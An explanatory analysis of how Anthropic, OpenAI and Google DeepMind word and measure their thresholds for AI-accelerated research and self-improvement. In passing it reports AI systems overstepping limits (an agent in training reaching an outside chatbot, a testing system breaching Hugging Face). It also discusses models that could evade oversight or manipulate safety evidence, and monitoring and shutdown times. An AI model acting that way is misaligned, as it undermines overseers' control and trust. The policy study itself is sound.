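A major advantage of a fixed baseline is that a company can detect an acceleration even when it is gradual. If the pace of progress rose by half every year, it would be about five times the original after four years (1.5⁴ ≈ 5.1). A company that compared each year only with the one before would never measure more than a 1.5-fold increase.

The 2024 baseline becomes harder to reconstruct over time, especially for High, which depends on how individual researchers worked. By October 2026 the median OpenAI researcher was using $2,400 worth of AI a day at the prices customers pay, 62% more than in September. The top tenth of users each used at least $23,000 worth. Researchers who have joined since 2024 have no 2024 baseline at the company. Those who were already there had chatbots and coding assistants, and OpenAI does not say whether to count these tools in the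 baseline.

OpenAI could recreate the baseline by asking some researchers to work with 2024 tools for a few weeks. That would be a large sacrifice, judging by what its staff would give up to keep their agents, and the result might still be misleading. After two years of directing agents, the researchers may have become slower at writing code themselves, which would make AI's help look larger than it was. They would also be working on 2026 research problems, perhaps with far more computing power than in 2024.

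The baseline for Critical is OpenAI's past progress, which the company can check against old models and records. It is harder to determine whether a model is "causing" the acceleration, as the wording requires. Suppose more chips and staff alone would have raised the pace to 2.5 times that of 2024, and AI then doubled it to five times. That pace meets the test, but AI contributed only a doubling, and OpenAI gives no rule for separating AI's contribution from that of chips and staff.

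Conversely, if good ideas had become so scarce that progress without AI would run at half its 2024 pace, AI that made research five times as fast would raise progress to only 2.5 times the 2024 pace. OpenAI would therefore not meet its lagging indicator, even though AI accounted for four-fifths of its progress. This case resembles the one that Anthropic excluded in July 2026.

### Is the Critical level too late?

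*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a May 2026 post on the discussion forum LessWrong, directly criticises the wording of Critical, arguing that OpenAI would recognise the level too late, could not measure it and would be judging itself.

The critic calculates that about three years' worth of progress would accumulate before the lagging indicator was met. The critic takes "several months" to mean six and assumes that the pace jumps from normal to five times normal and stays there. Those assumptions give 30 months of progress, so the critic's figure is about half a year too high.

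The assumption of a sudden jump is generous to OpenAI, as the critic acknowledges. If the pace climbed steadily from one to five over a year, it would average three, and that year would bring 36 months of progress. The six months at full pace would raise the total to 66 months, or five and a half years of progress in a year and a half, so three years is far too low on this path.

The critic also contrasts OpenAI's fivefold pace with Anthropic's twofold one. In that steady climb, the pace would double after three months and meet OpenAI's indicator fifteen months after that. But the contrast leaves out OpenAI's High level, which is meant to come earlier and has had no close equivalent at Anthropic since Anthropic dropped its junior-researcher level. High only partly answers the objection, because it calls for tighter security rather than the halt that Critical calls for until OpenAI has specified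 adequate safeguards.

The critic also complains that OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival releases a similar system without comparable protection. To do so, OpenAI would have to acknowledge it publicly, remain more protective than the rival, and judge that overall risk would not meaningfully increase. This clause affects OpenAI's response to a threshold, not whether a model has crossed it.

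### Could anyone measure a fivefold acceleration?

The critic's strongest point about measurement is that OpenAI defines neither a generation nor "several months". A company that can define both afterwards has a great deal of freedom over the result.

The critic also suggests that a fivefold acceleration might be indistinguishable from measurement error. The critic cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI of how quickly the algorithms used in the initial stage of training become more efficient. Its 95% confidence interval, apparently for the time efficiency takes to double, runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, a factor of about 3.2.

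That is less than five, and a rough calculation suggests that a true fivefold acceleration would be detectable. The midpoint of the interval, on a proportional scale, is about eight months, and each end differs from it by a factor of about 1.8. If an assessor measured two periods this precisely, with independent errors, the ratio between them would be uncertain by a factor of about 2.3 in either direction. A measured fivefold acceleration could then be anything from about 2.2-fold to 11-fold, so there would almost certainly have been some acceleration. A measured doubling, which is Anthropic's standard, could be no acceleration at all.

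OpenAI's high threshold is therefore easier to detect than Anthropic's lower one, which is one benefit of waiting. The uncertainty is probably larger than calculated, because a few months of data give a less precise trend than several years. The critic also notes that many recent gains come from later stages of training, where measurements are worse.

OpenAI has begun to publish some relevant evidence. Between March and October 2026, its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success varied by type of task, from 25% for writing the code that runs finished models to 79% for monitoring training runs. The company argues that AI developers should have to report such indicators publicly.

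These figures show how much research AI agents can do alone, which is relevant to full automation. Like the productivity estimates at Anthropic, they cannot be converted into a pace of progress.

### Who decides?

OpenAI decides for itself whether a model has crossed a threshold. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, which senior management can accept or reject. A board committee provides oversight. OpenAI reported that in the first decision under version 2, which covered o3 and the smaller o4-mini, the group concluded that neither model reached High in any category.

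This arrangement is the same for biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-improvement. According to the LessWrong post, they differ in who supplies evidence. In OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5, the critic finds outside evaluators for biology (the nonprofit SecureBio and CAISI, a US government centre) and cybersecurity (the security company Irregular, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute), but none for self-improvement.

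Outside evaluators would find self-improvement harder to test than biology or cybersecurity. They can give a model a biology question or a computer to break into without knowing much about OpenAI. To judge whether AI has sped up OpenAI's research, they would need its internal records and access to its staff. A company can allow this, as Anthropic did when METR spent eleven weeks there.

The critic wants independent bodies to make the decision, not just contribute evidence. OpenAI's framework does not provide for that. It allows for feedback from academics, independent experts and the US government "where appropriate", which leaves OpenAI to decide when to ask.

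### A two-month time horizon

In the LessWrong post, the critic proposes instead that development stop when a model's "p50 time horizon", as measured by an independent body, passes two months. This metric, from METR, is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The critic chose two months because a good researcher needs roughly that long, without AI, to write a paper that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, would accept.

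This trigger depends on what a model can do, so nobody has to work out how fast progress was in 2024, define a generation or separate AI's contribution from that of extra chips. A model could also meet it before research accelerated. The critic calls the two-month figure "somewhat arbitrary" and cares more about committing to some concrete number in advance.

Two months could mean about 340 hours of full-time work or about 1,460 hours of calendar time. If the time horizon doubles every three and a half months, as the critic assumes, the larger figure would take about seven months longer to reach. That is a large part of the two years the critic hopes remain for preparation.

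Testing would also be slow. To measure a horizon of two months, METR would need tasks that take skilled people about that long, plus some shorter and longer ones. Timing one person on each of 50 two-month tasks would take 100 months of labour. Models could become much more capable before the tests were ready. Short tasks take less labour to time, but extrapolating from them assumes that the trend continues.

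A 50% success rate may or may not be enough for a research agent, depending on how easily people can spot its failures. If they can check a paper in an afternoon, they can run the agent several times and keep the best result. But if a mistake takes weeks to find, an agent that fails half the time may slow them down.

A commenter on the post argued that any future limit would come too late, because each new model shortens the path to superintelligence and companies and countries cannot be trusted to pause later. The critic agreed that stopping immediately would be ideal but thought a future limit would be politically easier to accept. That argument supports having some threshold but does not help in choosing between two months and a fivefold pace.

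### Version 2 still applies

OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) that it would "evolve our Preparedness Framework" to combine its safeguards across training and deployment. It gave no date for the change and proposed no new wording for self-improvement. Its immediate concerns were a forthcoming model's hacking ability and an incident during testing in which its own system breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

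In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) used the stronger word "rewriting" and reported that most of the framework dated from December 2023. The self-improvement levels must have been written later, because they refer to o3 and to a 2024 baseline.

OpenAI has kept using the existing levels since the announcement. On 1 September, its *Path to Astra* applied the Critical cybersecurity level and linked to the April 2025 edition. In November, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber the same rating, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. The company's safety news page showed no new edition on 10 November. The 30 November proposal, an appeal to the whole industry, did not replace the framework. Version 2's wording for self-improvement therefore still applies.

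On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) published a second, similarly named document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to explain how its practices meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The announcement lists loss of control among the risks covered but gives no new trigger for self-improvement. It describes the Preparedness Framework as "the foundation" for how the company defines and manages the most serious risks, so the April 2025 definitions of High and Critical still apply.

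## How does Google DeepMind word its threshold?

Google DeepMind has two research-automation levels, one for a faster pace of AI progress and one for models that can replace research teams. Both are Critical Capability Levels, Google's term for capabilities at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes protective measures. In version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework, from April 2026, Google defines them as follows:

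- A model reaches ML R&D acceleration level 1 if it "has been used to accelerate AI development", with the result that AI progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates".
- A model reaches ML R&D automation level 1 if it "can fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" that is trying to improve AI capabilities, at "approximately comparable all-inclusive costs".

The acceleration level compares AI progress that has already happened with the earlier pace, and has no cost condition. The automation level describes what a model can do, whether or not anyone has used it that way, and compares the model with human teams on both work and cost. Google set both levels in 2024 and has since reworded each twice.

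| Version | Date | Acceleration | Automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 17 May 2024 | Could significantly speed up research at a leading lab, for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress | Could automate the whole research process at a fraction of human labour costs |
| 2.0 | 4 February 2025 | Can speed up AI progress substantially, or has done so, for example to twice its 2020–2024 rate | Can automate the whole research process at a competitive cost |
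| 3.0 and 3.1 | 22 September 2025 and 17 April 2026 | Has sped up AI progress substantially from historical rates | Can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost |

### From "could" to "has been used"

In version 1.0, a model reached the lower level if it "could significantly accelerate AI research at a cutting-edge lab if deployed widely". Google could therefore have declared the level reached based on tests, before its researchers had used the model. A model also qualified if it could speed up other research groups to a similar degree, which would have covered one that gave Google's own experts little help but let a less advanced group catch up quickly.

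Google DeepMind (2025) changed the threshold in version 2.0 to cover a model that "can or has been used to" accelerate AI development. A model could therefore meet it either by being predicted to accelerate development or by having already been used to do so. Version 3.0 kept only the second condition.

The change matters most for new models. Suppose Google finishes training a model in January that is good enough to double the pace of its research. Under version 2.0, the model reaches the level in January, provided Google recognises its abilities. Under version 3.1, it reaches the level only after researchers have adopted it and progress has sped up, which might be in September. A thief who copied the model in March would get the same help with building more powerful models. Google gives that danger as its reason for the level, but under version 3.1 the model would not yet have reached the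 level that calls for stronger security.

Google did not explain why it removed "can". It may have done so because it had come to see the risk differently. Versions 1.0 and 2.0 classed research automation as a form of misuse, meaning a risk from what other people might do with a model. Version 3.0 gave it a separate category and added the concern that such models might be better able to undermine human control. A record of how Google has used its models is more relevant to that concern than to misuse by others. However, the announcement of version 3.0, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), still described the levels as covering models that "could accelerate AI research and development to potentially destabilizing levels".

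The new wording also makes it harder to say which model has reached the level. If four successive models each make research 1.2 times as fast, together they roughly double its pace (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07). The fourth model has reached the level if Google compares the total with the historical rate, but none of them has if Google counts only what each model added. Google expects acceleration to come from "systems of models integrated with workflows, rather than the model alone".

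### Why Google's threefold and twofold examples may be equivalent

Version 1.0 gave tripling the pace of algorithmic progress as an example of significant acceleration, while version 2.0 gave doubling the pace of AI progress. Better algorithms are only one source of AI progress, so the second example is not necessarily easier to meet.

In Anthropic's illustration, compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, so tripling the pace of algorithmic progress alone exactly doubles the overall pace. With those figures, Google's two examples describe the same acceleration. If algorithms contributed more than half of normal progress, the version 1.0 example would be harder to meet than the other.

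Google gave both numbers only as examples, not strict limits, but outsiders could tell from them roughly how much acceleration the company had in mind. Version 2.0 also named the baseline years, 2020 to 2024. Google removed the number and the years in version 3.0 and did not restore them in version 3.1. This made the definition of acceleration less precise, although Flynn and colleagues wrote that Google had "sharpened" its definitions to identify the most critical threats.

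### How much faster is "substantially"?

Google DeepMind's threshold doesn't include a number or a baseline period, so assessors can agree about the data and still disagree about whether Google has reached the level. For example, an index of AI capabilities might rise by 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14 points in five successive years, after which researchers start to rely heavily on AI. The table shows how a gain of 15 or 20 points in the next year would compare with three versions of the historical rate.

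| Historical rate | If the index gains 15 points | If the index gains 20 points |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the five years (10 points) | 1.5 times as fast | 2 times as fast |
| Latest year (14 points) | 1.07 times as fast | 1.43 times as fast |
| Continued trend (16 points) | 0.94 times as fast | 1.25 times as fast |

An assessor who uses the average could reasonably call a gain of 15 points a substantial acceleration, because it is 50% above that average. Another could reply that the yearly gain had already been growing by two points each year, so 16 points was expected and 15 is slightly below the trend. A gain of 20 points is double the average but 25% above the trend, and 25% may or may not be substantial.

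Version 2.0's wording would have narrowed this dispute. If the five years were 2020 to 2024, the natural baseline would have been their average, and 20 points would have matched Google's example of a doubling. Assessors could still have argued about 15 points, since Google gave doubling only as an example.

Leaving out the number has some advantages. Estimates of research speed are so imprecise that it would often be unclear whether a company had crossed a limit of exactly two, as with METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for Anthropic. Google can also act on a smaller acceleration if it looks dangerous. But it could just as easily decide that a 2.5-fold acceleration is not substantial, and critics would have no figure in the policy to prove it wrong. Google could also include recent years of AI-assisted research in its "historical rates", which would make a fast pace look normal.

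### Replacing "any team"

In versions 1.0 and 2.0, a model had to be able to automate the whole "AI R&D pipeline", meaning all the work of developing AI, to reach the automation level. Since version 3.0, the level has been defined by the work of a research team, but the phrase "any team" is ambiguous. If Google had 50 teams working on AI capabilities, it could mean that a model can replace each of them, or that it can replace at least one.

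The first meaning is close to Anthropic's test of replacing the entire research staff. A model might satisfy the second much earlier by taking over a team whose work is repetitive and easy to check. Google probably intends the first, because it justifies the level by warning that such a model could help someone reach far greater capabilities in a short time, which automating one routine team would hardly do.

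A model that could replace each of the 50 teams might still be unable to run the whole organisation. Somebody has to decide which projects to drop and how to divide the chips between teams, and it is unclear whether the people who do this count as a team of researchers.

The cost condition has become easier to meet. Version 1.0 required models to do the work at "a fraction of human labor costs". Google added that this could lead to hyperbolic growth in AI capabilities, in which each doubling takes less time than the last. Cheap automation would make such growth more likely, because a company could afford many more artificial researchers than human ones. Version 2.0 required only that the cost be competitive with that of people who use AI tools, and the present wording requires roughly equal costs.

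If a human team costs $10 million a year, a model that does the same work for $10 million meets Google's current condition but would have failed the one in version 1.0. A model that costs $30 million probably fails the current condition as well, but would pass Anthropic's, which allows up to five times the human cost.

The result also depends on what "all-inclusive" covers, which Google does not define. Suppose the team's experiments use another $90 million of computing. If a model replaces the $10 million staff for $30 million and runs the same experiments, the total rises from $100 million to $120 million. The two totals are roughly comparable, even though the model costs three times as much as the people it replaces.

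### Google's own research as evidence

Google may judge both levels partly by how much it has sped up its own research, according to a note in which it contrasts research automation with other risks.

For most dangerous capabilities, a developer's tests may understate what a determined outsider could achieve with a model. Testers might spend two weeks trying to get the model to help with a cyberattack, while a criminal group could spend six months and find methods the testers missed. Google therefore has to interpret its test results cautiously. Research automation is different because AI research is Google's own business. The company does not expect other groups to put "significantly more effort" into it, so its results should be a fair guide to what others could achieve with the same model.

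Google's record can show changes in research speed that test scores miss. Tests tend to consist of separate tasks with clear answers, while research also involves choosing what to try, coordinating with colleagues and waiting for chips. A model might solve 80% of the test tasks, but if people have to check everything it does, a ten-month project might still take nine months. Automation would seem close judging by the test score, but the record would show research going only about 11% faster. A model with mediocre scores can also speed up research more than its scores would lead people to expect, for example by saving every researcher an hour a day.

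One weakness in the argument about effort is that a rival might use a model better without working harder. If acceleration comes from combining models with workflows, as Google expects, a company with better workflows could get more out of a stolen Google model than Google does. A steady pace at Google might also be due to a shortage of chips or slow adoption by staff. A new model has no record, so Google has to rely on tests and experience with earlier models.

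As at OpenAI, outsiders cannot check this evidence without the company's internal records. Google's framework does not guarantee anyone access to those records. frontierrisk's review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, written by a member of the GovAI team, objects that Google does not specify when it would involve outside experts or what information they would receive.

According to thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google's October 2026 safety report on the model of that name introduced a "holistic assessment of the degree of ML R&D automation within Google DeepMind". In a holistic assessment, a company weighs the results of many tests together to reach an overall judgement. thezvi warns that this approach works only if the company has a strong safety culture and keeps to the spirit of its rules.

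Koray Kavukcuoglu, who became head of Google DeepMind in August 2026, said in November that AI models were increasingly helping to develop their successors and that this was driving the recent leap in Google's models (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). His description closely resembles the first half of the acceleration trigger, that a model "has been used to accelerate AI development". But without a figure for the pace of progress, nobody outside Google can tell whether the second half also holds.

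### Is there any earlier warning?

Version 3.1 introduced Tracked Capability Levels, which are lower levels for significant but not severe harm. A model reaches the level for stealth and situational awareness if its situational awareness and ability to evade basic oversight are strong enough that Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control" without further safeguards. Google then reviews the risk periodically, including the risk from in-house use.

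Versions 2.0 and 3.0 had a nearly identical level called Instrumental Reasoning Level 1. They also had a second level, for models that might undermine human control even while people or software monitored their output, but Google left it out of version 3.1. frontierrisk calls the definition of the remaining level "notably vague" because it is unclear which tests would decide whether a model had reached that level.

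Google puts this level in the same category as research automation, but the level does not measure research speed. A model could be very good at hiding what it does without speeding up any research, and one that doubled the pace of research could still be easy to monitor. The only other Tracked Capability Level concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (Rijo, 2026, *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*). Google therefore has no lower level for a smaller acceleration of research, such as 1.3 times.

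Google sets an alert threshold slightly below each Critical Capability Level, which is the closest thing to early notice. It warns that a model may reach the level before the next full assessment. In version 3.0, Google said it could base this alert on its own research progress instead of test scores. Version 3.1 omits that sentence but allows alert thresholds in general to draw on "other sources of information", so the company can presumably still use its own progress. Because Google gives no number for the acceleration level, outsiders cannot tell whether the alert would come at 1.2 times the historical pace or at 1.8 times.

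Early notice also depends on how often Google tests its models. In version 1.0 it aimed to test them after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model for use. If effective compute grows 9-fold a year, a sixfold increase takes about ten months. At twice that pace, or 81-fold a year, it takes about five, so these compute-based tests would have become more frequent automatically as progress sped up.

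Google has since dropped that schedule. In version 3.1 it promises a full assessment before it first releases a new model outside the company, except for low-risk releases such as those to a few trusted testers. It may run some tests more often if progress is using up its safety buffer, but it does not have to. By the time of the release, Google's researchers may already have been using the model for months.

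## Does any of the three policies refer to safety readiness?

All three policies refer to safety readiness, but none makes it part of the threshold for research automation. Whether a company has reached its threshold depends on what its models can do or how fast AI is progressing. Readiness appears in the reasons for having a threshold, in some of the testing rules, and in the conditions for continuing after the threshold is reached.

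The table compares the versions in force in August 2026: Anthropic's version 3.4, OpenAI's version 2 and Google's version 3.1. "Yes" means the text refers to the state of safeguards, oversight or evaluations.

| Place in the policy | Anthropic | OpenAI (Critical level) | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | No: "double the rate of progress", or models that can replace the research staff | No: "1/5th the wall-clock time of equivalent progress in 2024", or a superhuman research agent | No: "substantially accelerating from historical rates", or models that can replace research teams |
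| Stated reason | Yes in 2024: "outpacing our ability to evaluate and address emerging risks". Now threats could "develop very quickly" | Yes: "our current oversight practices are insufficient" | Yes: could "reduce society's overall ability to manage AI risks" |
| Evaluation schedule | No: a Risk Report "every 3-6 months" | Partly: depends on whether "an existing Safeguards Report" covers the risk | Partly: more tests if the "safety buffer is no longer adequate" |
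| Response | Yes, in some competitive situations: "a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained" | Yes: a halt "until we have specified safeguards and security controls" | Yes, before release and high-risk internal use: residual risk at "an acceptable level" |

### Why the triggers leave safeguards out

The omission is at least partly deliberate. Google defines every Critical Capability Level by the risk a model may pose "absent mitigation measures". It first assesses inherent risk, the danger a model would pose without special safeguards, and then residual risk, the danger that remains with them in place. OpenAI makes a similar division. It tests a version of the model that almost never refuses a request on safety grounds, records the results in a Capabilities Report, and describes the protections in a separate Safeguards Report.

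Ignoring safeguards when judging whether a model has reached a threshold works well for biological weapons. A model's filters don't affect whether it contains enough knowledge to guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen. If a company counted the filters, it could argue that a well-protected model had never reached the threshold, and might then stop checking that the protection still worked.

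Research automation is different because much of the danger lies in safety work falling behind. An assessor can measure the danger of a model's biological knowledge while assuming the model has no filters. But an assessor who sets safeguards aside when evaluating research automation can't judge whether capabilities are advancing faster than those safeguards.

Google's level for stealth and situational awareness is different, because it depends partly on how well a model can evade basic oversight. The same model could therefore reach that level at a company with weak basic oversight but not at one with better oversight. The test is only partly relative, since Google also tells assessors to disregard any additional safeguards. Still, it shows that Google is willing to compare a model with the means of controlling it. Section 3.2.2 of the same framework, which defines Google's two research-automation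 levels, contains no such comparison.

### Outpacing whom?

When Anthropic added its first research-automation threshold in October 2024, it explained in the changelog that AI might advance faster than the company could evaluate and address the risks. Anthropic was comparing the speed of research with that of safety work. In version 3.4, this explanation appears only in the record of past changes. Beside the current threshold, Anthropic gives a reason based on speed alone, that faster AI research could make all the other threats develop very quickly. It also mentions dangers to international security and the global balance of power.

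Anthropic raises a related concern in its recommendations to the industry. It warns that by the time models reach this threshold, they may be doing much of the research behind risk assessments and may be able to manipulate the evidence. It therefore asks for very high standards of proof. In that situation, a safety team could finish all its work on time without knowing whether to trust the results.

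Anthropic has expressed the concern more directly outside its policy. In September 2026 it warned that AI systems could become harder to understand or control if the models sped up the work of improving themselves, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude starts building its own successor as AI safety debate intensifies* (2026). Anthropic gave its clearest warning in an amendment to its stock-market filing, shortly before it declared the threshold met. It said that using AI in research could speed up model development so much that it could not develop, test and introduce suitable safety measures fast enough, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which cites TechCrunch.

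The warning is close to a relative reading of the threshold, but it describes a risk to prospective buyers of Anthropic's shares and does not affect when the threshold counts as met. UA.News also reports that Anthropic is considering changing its policy to preserve human control over the development of its most advanced models, so the wording may change again.

OpenAI states its concern next to the trigger for its Critical level: new capabilities and risks could emerge too fast for its current oversight practices to identify and mitigate them. If OpenAI improved those practices, they would keep up with faster progress than before, but the trigger would still be a fivefold pace.

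OpenAI's High level is more like a deadline for safety work. OpenAI expects the Critical level to require large investments in safety research, operations and security, and wants to have made "significant progress" on them by the time it reaches High. Yet the only safeguards it lists specifically for self-improvement at High are security controls. For cybersecurity at the same level, it also lists safeguards against misuse and, when it uses a model widely in-house, against misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions). A general rule requires adequate protection before OpenAI releases any High model. Even so, OpenAI could reach High without significant progress in safety research and still meet the one requirement specific to self-improvement.

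Anthropic and OpenAI write about their own ability to keep up, while Google's broader reason is that research-automation capabilities could leave society as a whole less able to manage AI risks. Google's reason would be the hardest to turn into a trigger. A company can list the evaluations it has not finished and the safeguards it has not tested, but society's readiness also depends on regulators, rival developers and the people who defend computer networks, and no one keeps a list of everything they still have to do.

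### Google's "safety buffer"

Google comes closest to a relative rule in its section on testing. It may test its models more often, or move its alert thresholds, "if the rate of progress suggests our safety buffer is no longer adequate". Google doesn't define the buffer, but it appears to be the gap between an alert threshold and the Critical Capability Level just above it.

Suppose the Critical Capability Level is 80 points on some scale, models gain 2 points a month, and Google assesses them every five months. Models gain 10 points between assessments, so an alert threshold of 70 is just low enough to trigger an alert before a model reaches the level. If progress doubles to 4 points a month, a model could score 69 at one assessment, triggering no alert, and its successor could reach 89 by the next. Google could lower the alert threshold to 60 or test every two and a half months, in either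 case leaving the Critical Capability Level at 80.

Google therefore compares the speed of AI progress with the speed of its own evaluations, which are part of safety readiness. But it uses the result only to decide when to test and when to raise an alert. An inadequate buffer does not mean that a model has reached the Critical Capability Level, and Google doesn't have to act on one, since it says only that it "may" respond.

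The buffer also seems to allow for the time between assessments but not for the time needed to build safeguards. In the example, models would go from 70 to 80 in five months even at the original pace, so an alert at 70 would come too late if safeguards took eight months to build. Google starts preparing its response when a model reaches an alert threshold, so it could reasonably take building time into account. It can also raise an alert threshold if it judges that the risks are acceptable and the models are still far from the Critical Capability Level.

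Faster AI research would use up the buffer for every danger, including biological weapons and cyberattacks. So reaching the acceleration level would be good evidence that Google should test for all of them more often, but Google does not list more frequent testing among the measures required at that level.

### When the other two companies test

OpenAI's framework refers to readiness in its testing rules, which cover any new deployment that might reach a threshold "whose corresponding risks are not addressed by an existing Safeguards Report". Good safeguards can therefore spare OpenAI a new assessment, but the threshold stays the same even if safeguards are poor.

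OpenAI also adopted more automated tests in version 2 because it was releasing models more often. It keeps slower investigations, such as laboratory studies, for cases where its advisers want more evidence. The automated tests should help evaluators keep up with faster releases of models that might assist with biology or hacking. They are less useful for the fivefold trigger, since a quick test of one model can hardly show how fast OpenAI's research has progressed over several months.

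Anthropic mostly reports on a regular schedule, through its Risk Reports. It publishes an extra analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. It also does so within 30 days of determining that a model used only in-house could pose much greater risks from automated research than any it has already analysed publicly.

In 2024, Anthropic instead promised a full assessment after effective compute grew fourfold or after six months' worth of improvements following the main training run. If effective compute grows 9-fold a year, as Anthropic's footnote illustrates, fourfold growth takes about seven and a half months, or less than four at double the pace. At that doubled pace, two reports six months apart under the present schedule would be separated by what used to be a year's progress, though the extra analyses would fill part of the gap.

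In its 2024 schedule, Anthropic doubled the interval between assessments from three months of such improvements to six, because it had found that its teams were testing so often that they had too little time to test thoroughly or improve their methods. The state of safety work did change a rule in this case, but the change gave evaluators more time and did not slow model development.

In each Risk Report, Anthropic must discuss whether it has crossed a threshold and, where relevant, whether it meets the safety standard recommended for that threshold. Readers can therefore see capability and readiness together, but Anthropic has no rule for combining them into one judgement of whether capabilities are outpacing readiness.

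### What each company must do at the threshold

Safety readiness matters most in what the companies commit to do when a threshold is reached. METR's survey of safety frameworks found that they commonly include a commitment to stop development if dangerous capabilities emerge before the right safeguards can be put in place. The three companies' versions of that commitment differ considerably.

OpenAI's policy is the strictest on paper. At the Critical level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. That clause alone would let OpenAI resume before building the safeguards, but another part of the framework requires Critical models to have adequate safeguards during development, so a written specification should not be enough.

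OpenAI wrote in the same edition that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached a Critical level. But version 2 was still in force in September 2026, when OpenAI placed its Astra model at the Critical level in cybersecurity, which calls for the same response.

A later document adds conditions for individual models. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI said on 18 November that it reviews a model and its safeguards before moving the model from research to staff use, and again before releasing it. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model.

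The document also gives figures for some parts of readiness. OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of the command. When an agent in training reached an outside chatbot on 20 September, the monitoring system detected it within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but stopping the work took two and a half hours. These times are some evidence of whether OpenAI could control a model that misbehaved, but they are not used to decide whether its research has become dangerously fast.

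Anthropic has a plan for itself, a more demanding set of recommendations for the industry, and a promise to delay that depends on its competitors. It expects to carry out the plan whatever its competitors do. The plan includes ambitious security research, systematic tests of how its models behave, and logs of all critical AI development activities, with AI used to search the logs for threats. Anthropic is not obliged to stop development while any of this work is unfinished.

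Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that on 6 October 2026 the company completed one part of the plan, an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards, nearly three months ahead of its target. It had compared the system with outside researchers who earned rewards for defeating its biological-weapons filters between April and September. Anthropic completed the system about five weeks before declaring its research-automation threshold met, but completing it is little evidence of whether people can oversee automated research. The target date was also fixed, so it would not have moved if research had sped up.

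The recommendations to the industry are closer to a test of readiness. A developer at this threshold should have a strong argument that neither state-backed attackers nor its own employees could use its models to cause a catastrophe, and that the models themselves are unlikely to cause one. Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to following these recommendations alone. It promises to delay development and deployment in only two situations:

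- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a model past the threshold, it will delay as needed until it has a strong safety argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- **All the relevant competitors are careful.** If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good.

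If even one careless competitor is close behind, neither promise applies, though Anthropic says it would still strongly consider a pause. Anthropic's own safety readiness could be the same in all these cases, and whether it had promised to wait would depend on its competitors' actions.

Once a model reaches either research-automation level, Google requires a safety case and an acceptable residual risk before releasing it or putting it to high-risk use internally. Google does not require these for further development, although its security conditions still apply. It could therefore train a more powerful successor before finishing the current model's safety case.

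Google gives automating machine-learning research as an example of high-risk internal use, so staff could keep training the successor but could not have the current model automate the work until the company had accepted the risk. However, a model reaches the acceleration level only once its use has sped up progress, so the requirement for a safety case would come too late for that use and could apply only to what came next. Google says it may introduce safeguards earlier where appropriate.

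### OpenAI's proposals go further than its framework

OpenAI has come closer to a relative rule in its recent advice to governments and other developers. In September 2026 it proposed international standards that would include shared measures of self-improvement and rules on human oversight that trigger an immediate review (InfoCom, *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI*, 2026). OpenAI wrote in the post, which Business Today quotes, that the decision to proceed with autonomous self-improvement "must depend on our ability to preserve human control".

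On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for limits on how far AI may surpass people. He wrote that these limits "can increase over time as confidence in safety measures increases", in a post reproduced in РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold, and that the first threshold would prioritise how well people can monitor a model.

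Under this proposal, the permitted level of capability would rise as safety measures improved. But the proposal limits how capable a model may be, whereas a research-automation threshold is partly about how fast capabilities improve. A company could also pass the early capability thresholds safely and then fall behind on safety measures as the intervals between thresholds shortened. The proposal has not changed OpenAI's own trigger.

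### Do the numbers stand for the point at which oversight fails?

There are two ways to explain why readiness appears in the reasons but not in the triggers. Anthropic and OpenAI may have estimated how much acceleration their oversight could withstand and used that as the trigger, so that they would need to check only the speed. Or they may have chosen figures that seemed large enough to be alarming, without connecting them to readiness.

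OpenAI's text gives the stand-in explanation some support. OpenAI describes an acceleration that reaches "the point where" oversight is no longer sufficient, and it accepts a risk category only if its tests can "closely track the potential for the severe harm". If the harm comes from failing oversight, the threshold should be near the point where oversight fails. A stand-in could also include a safety margin. METR calls Anthropic's threshold an "early warning threshold", which fits METR's judgement that Anthropic may have crossed it while the risks were still low.

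A stand-in would need a calculation behind it, however. In the simplest case, a company's safety staff work on one model at a time and take just as long over each one when research speeds up. They begin to fall behind when

speed-up = usual time between models ÷ time needed for safety work

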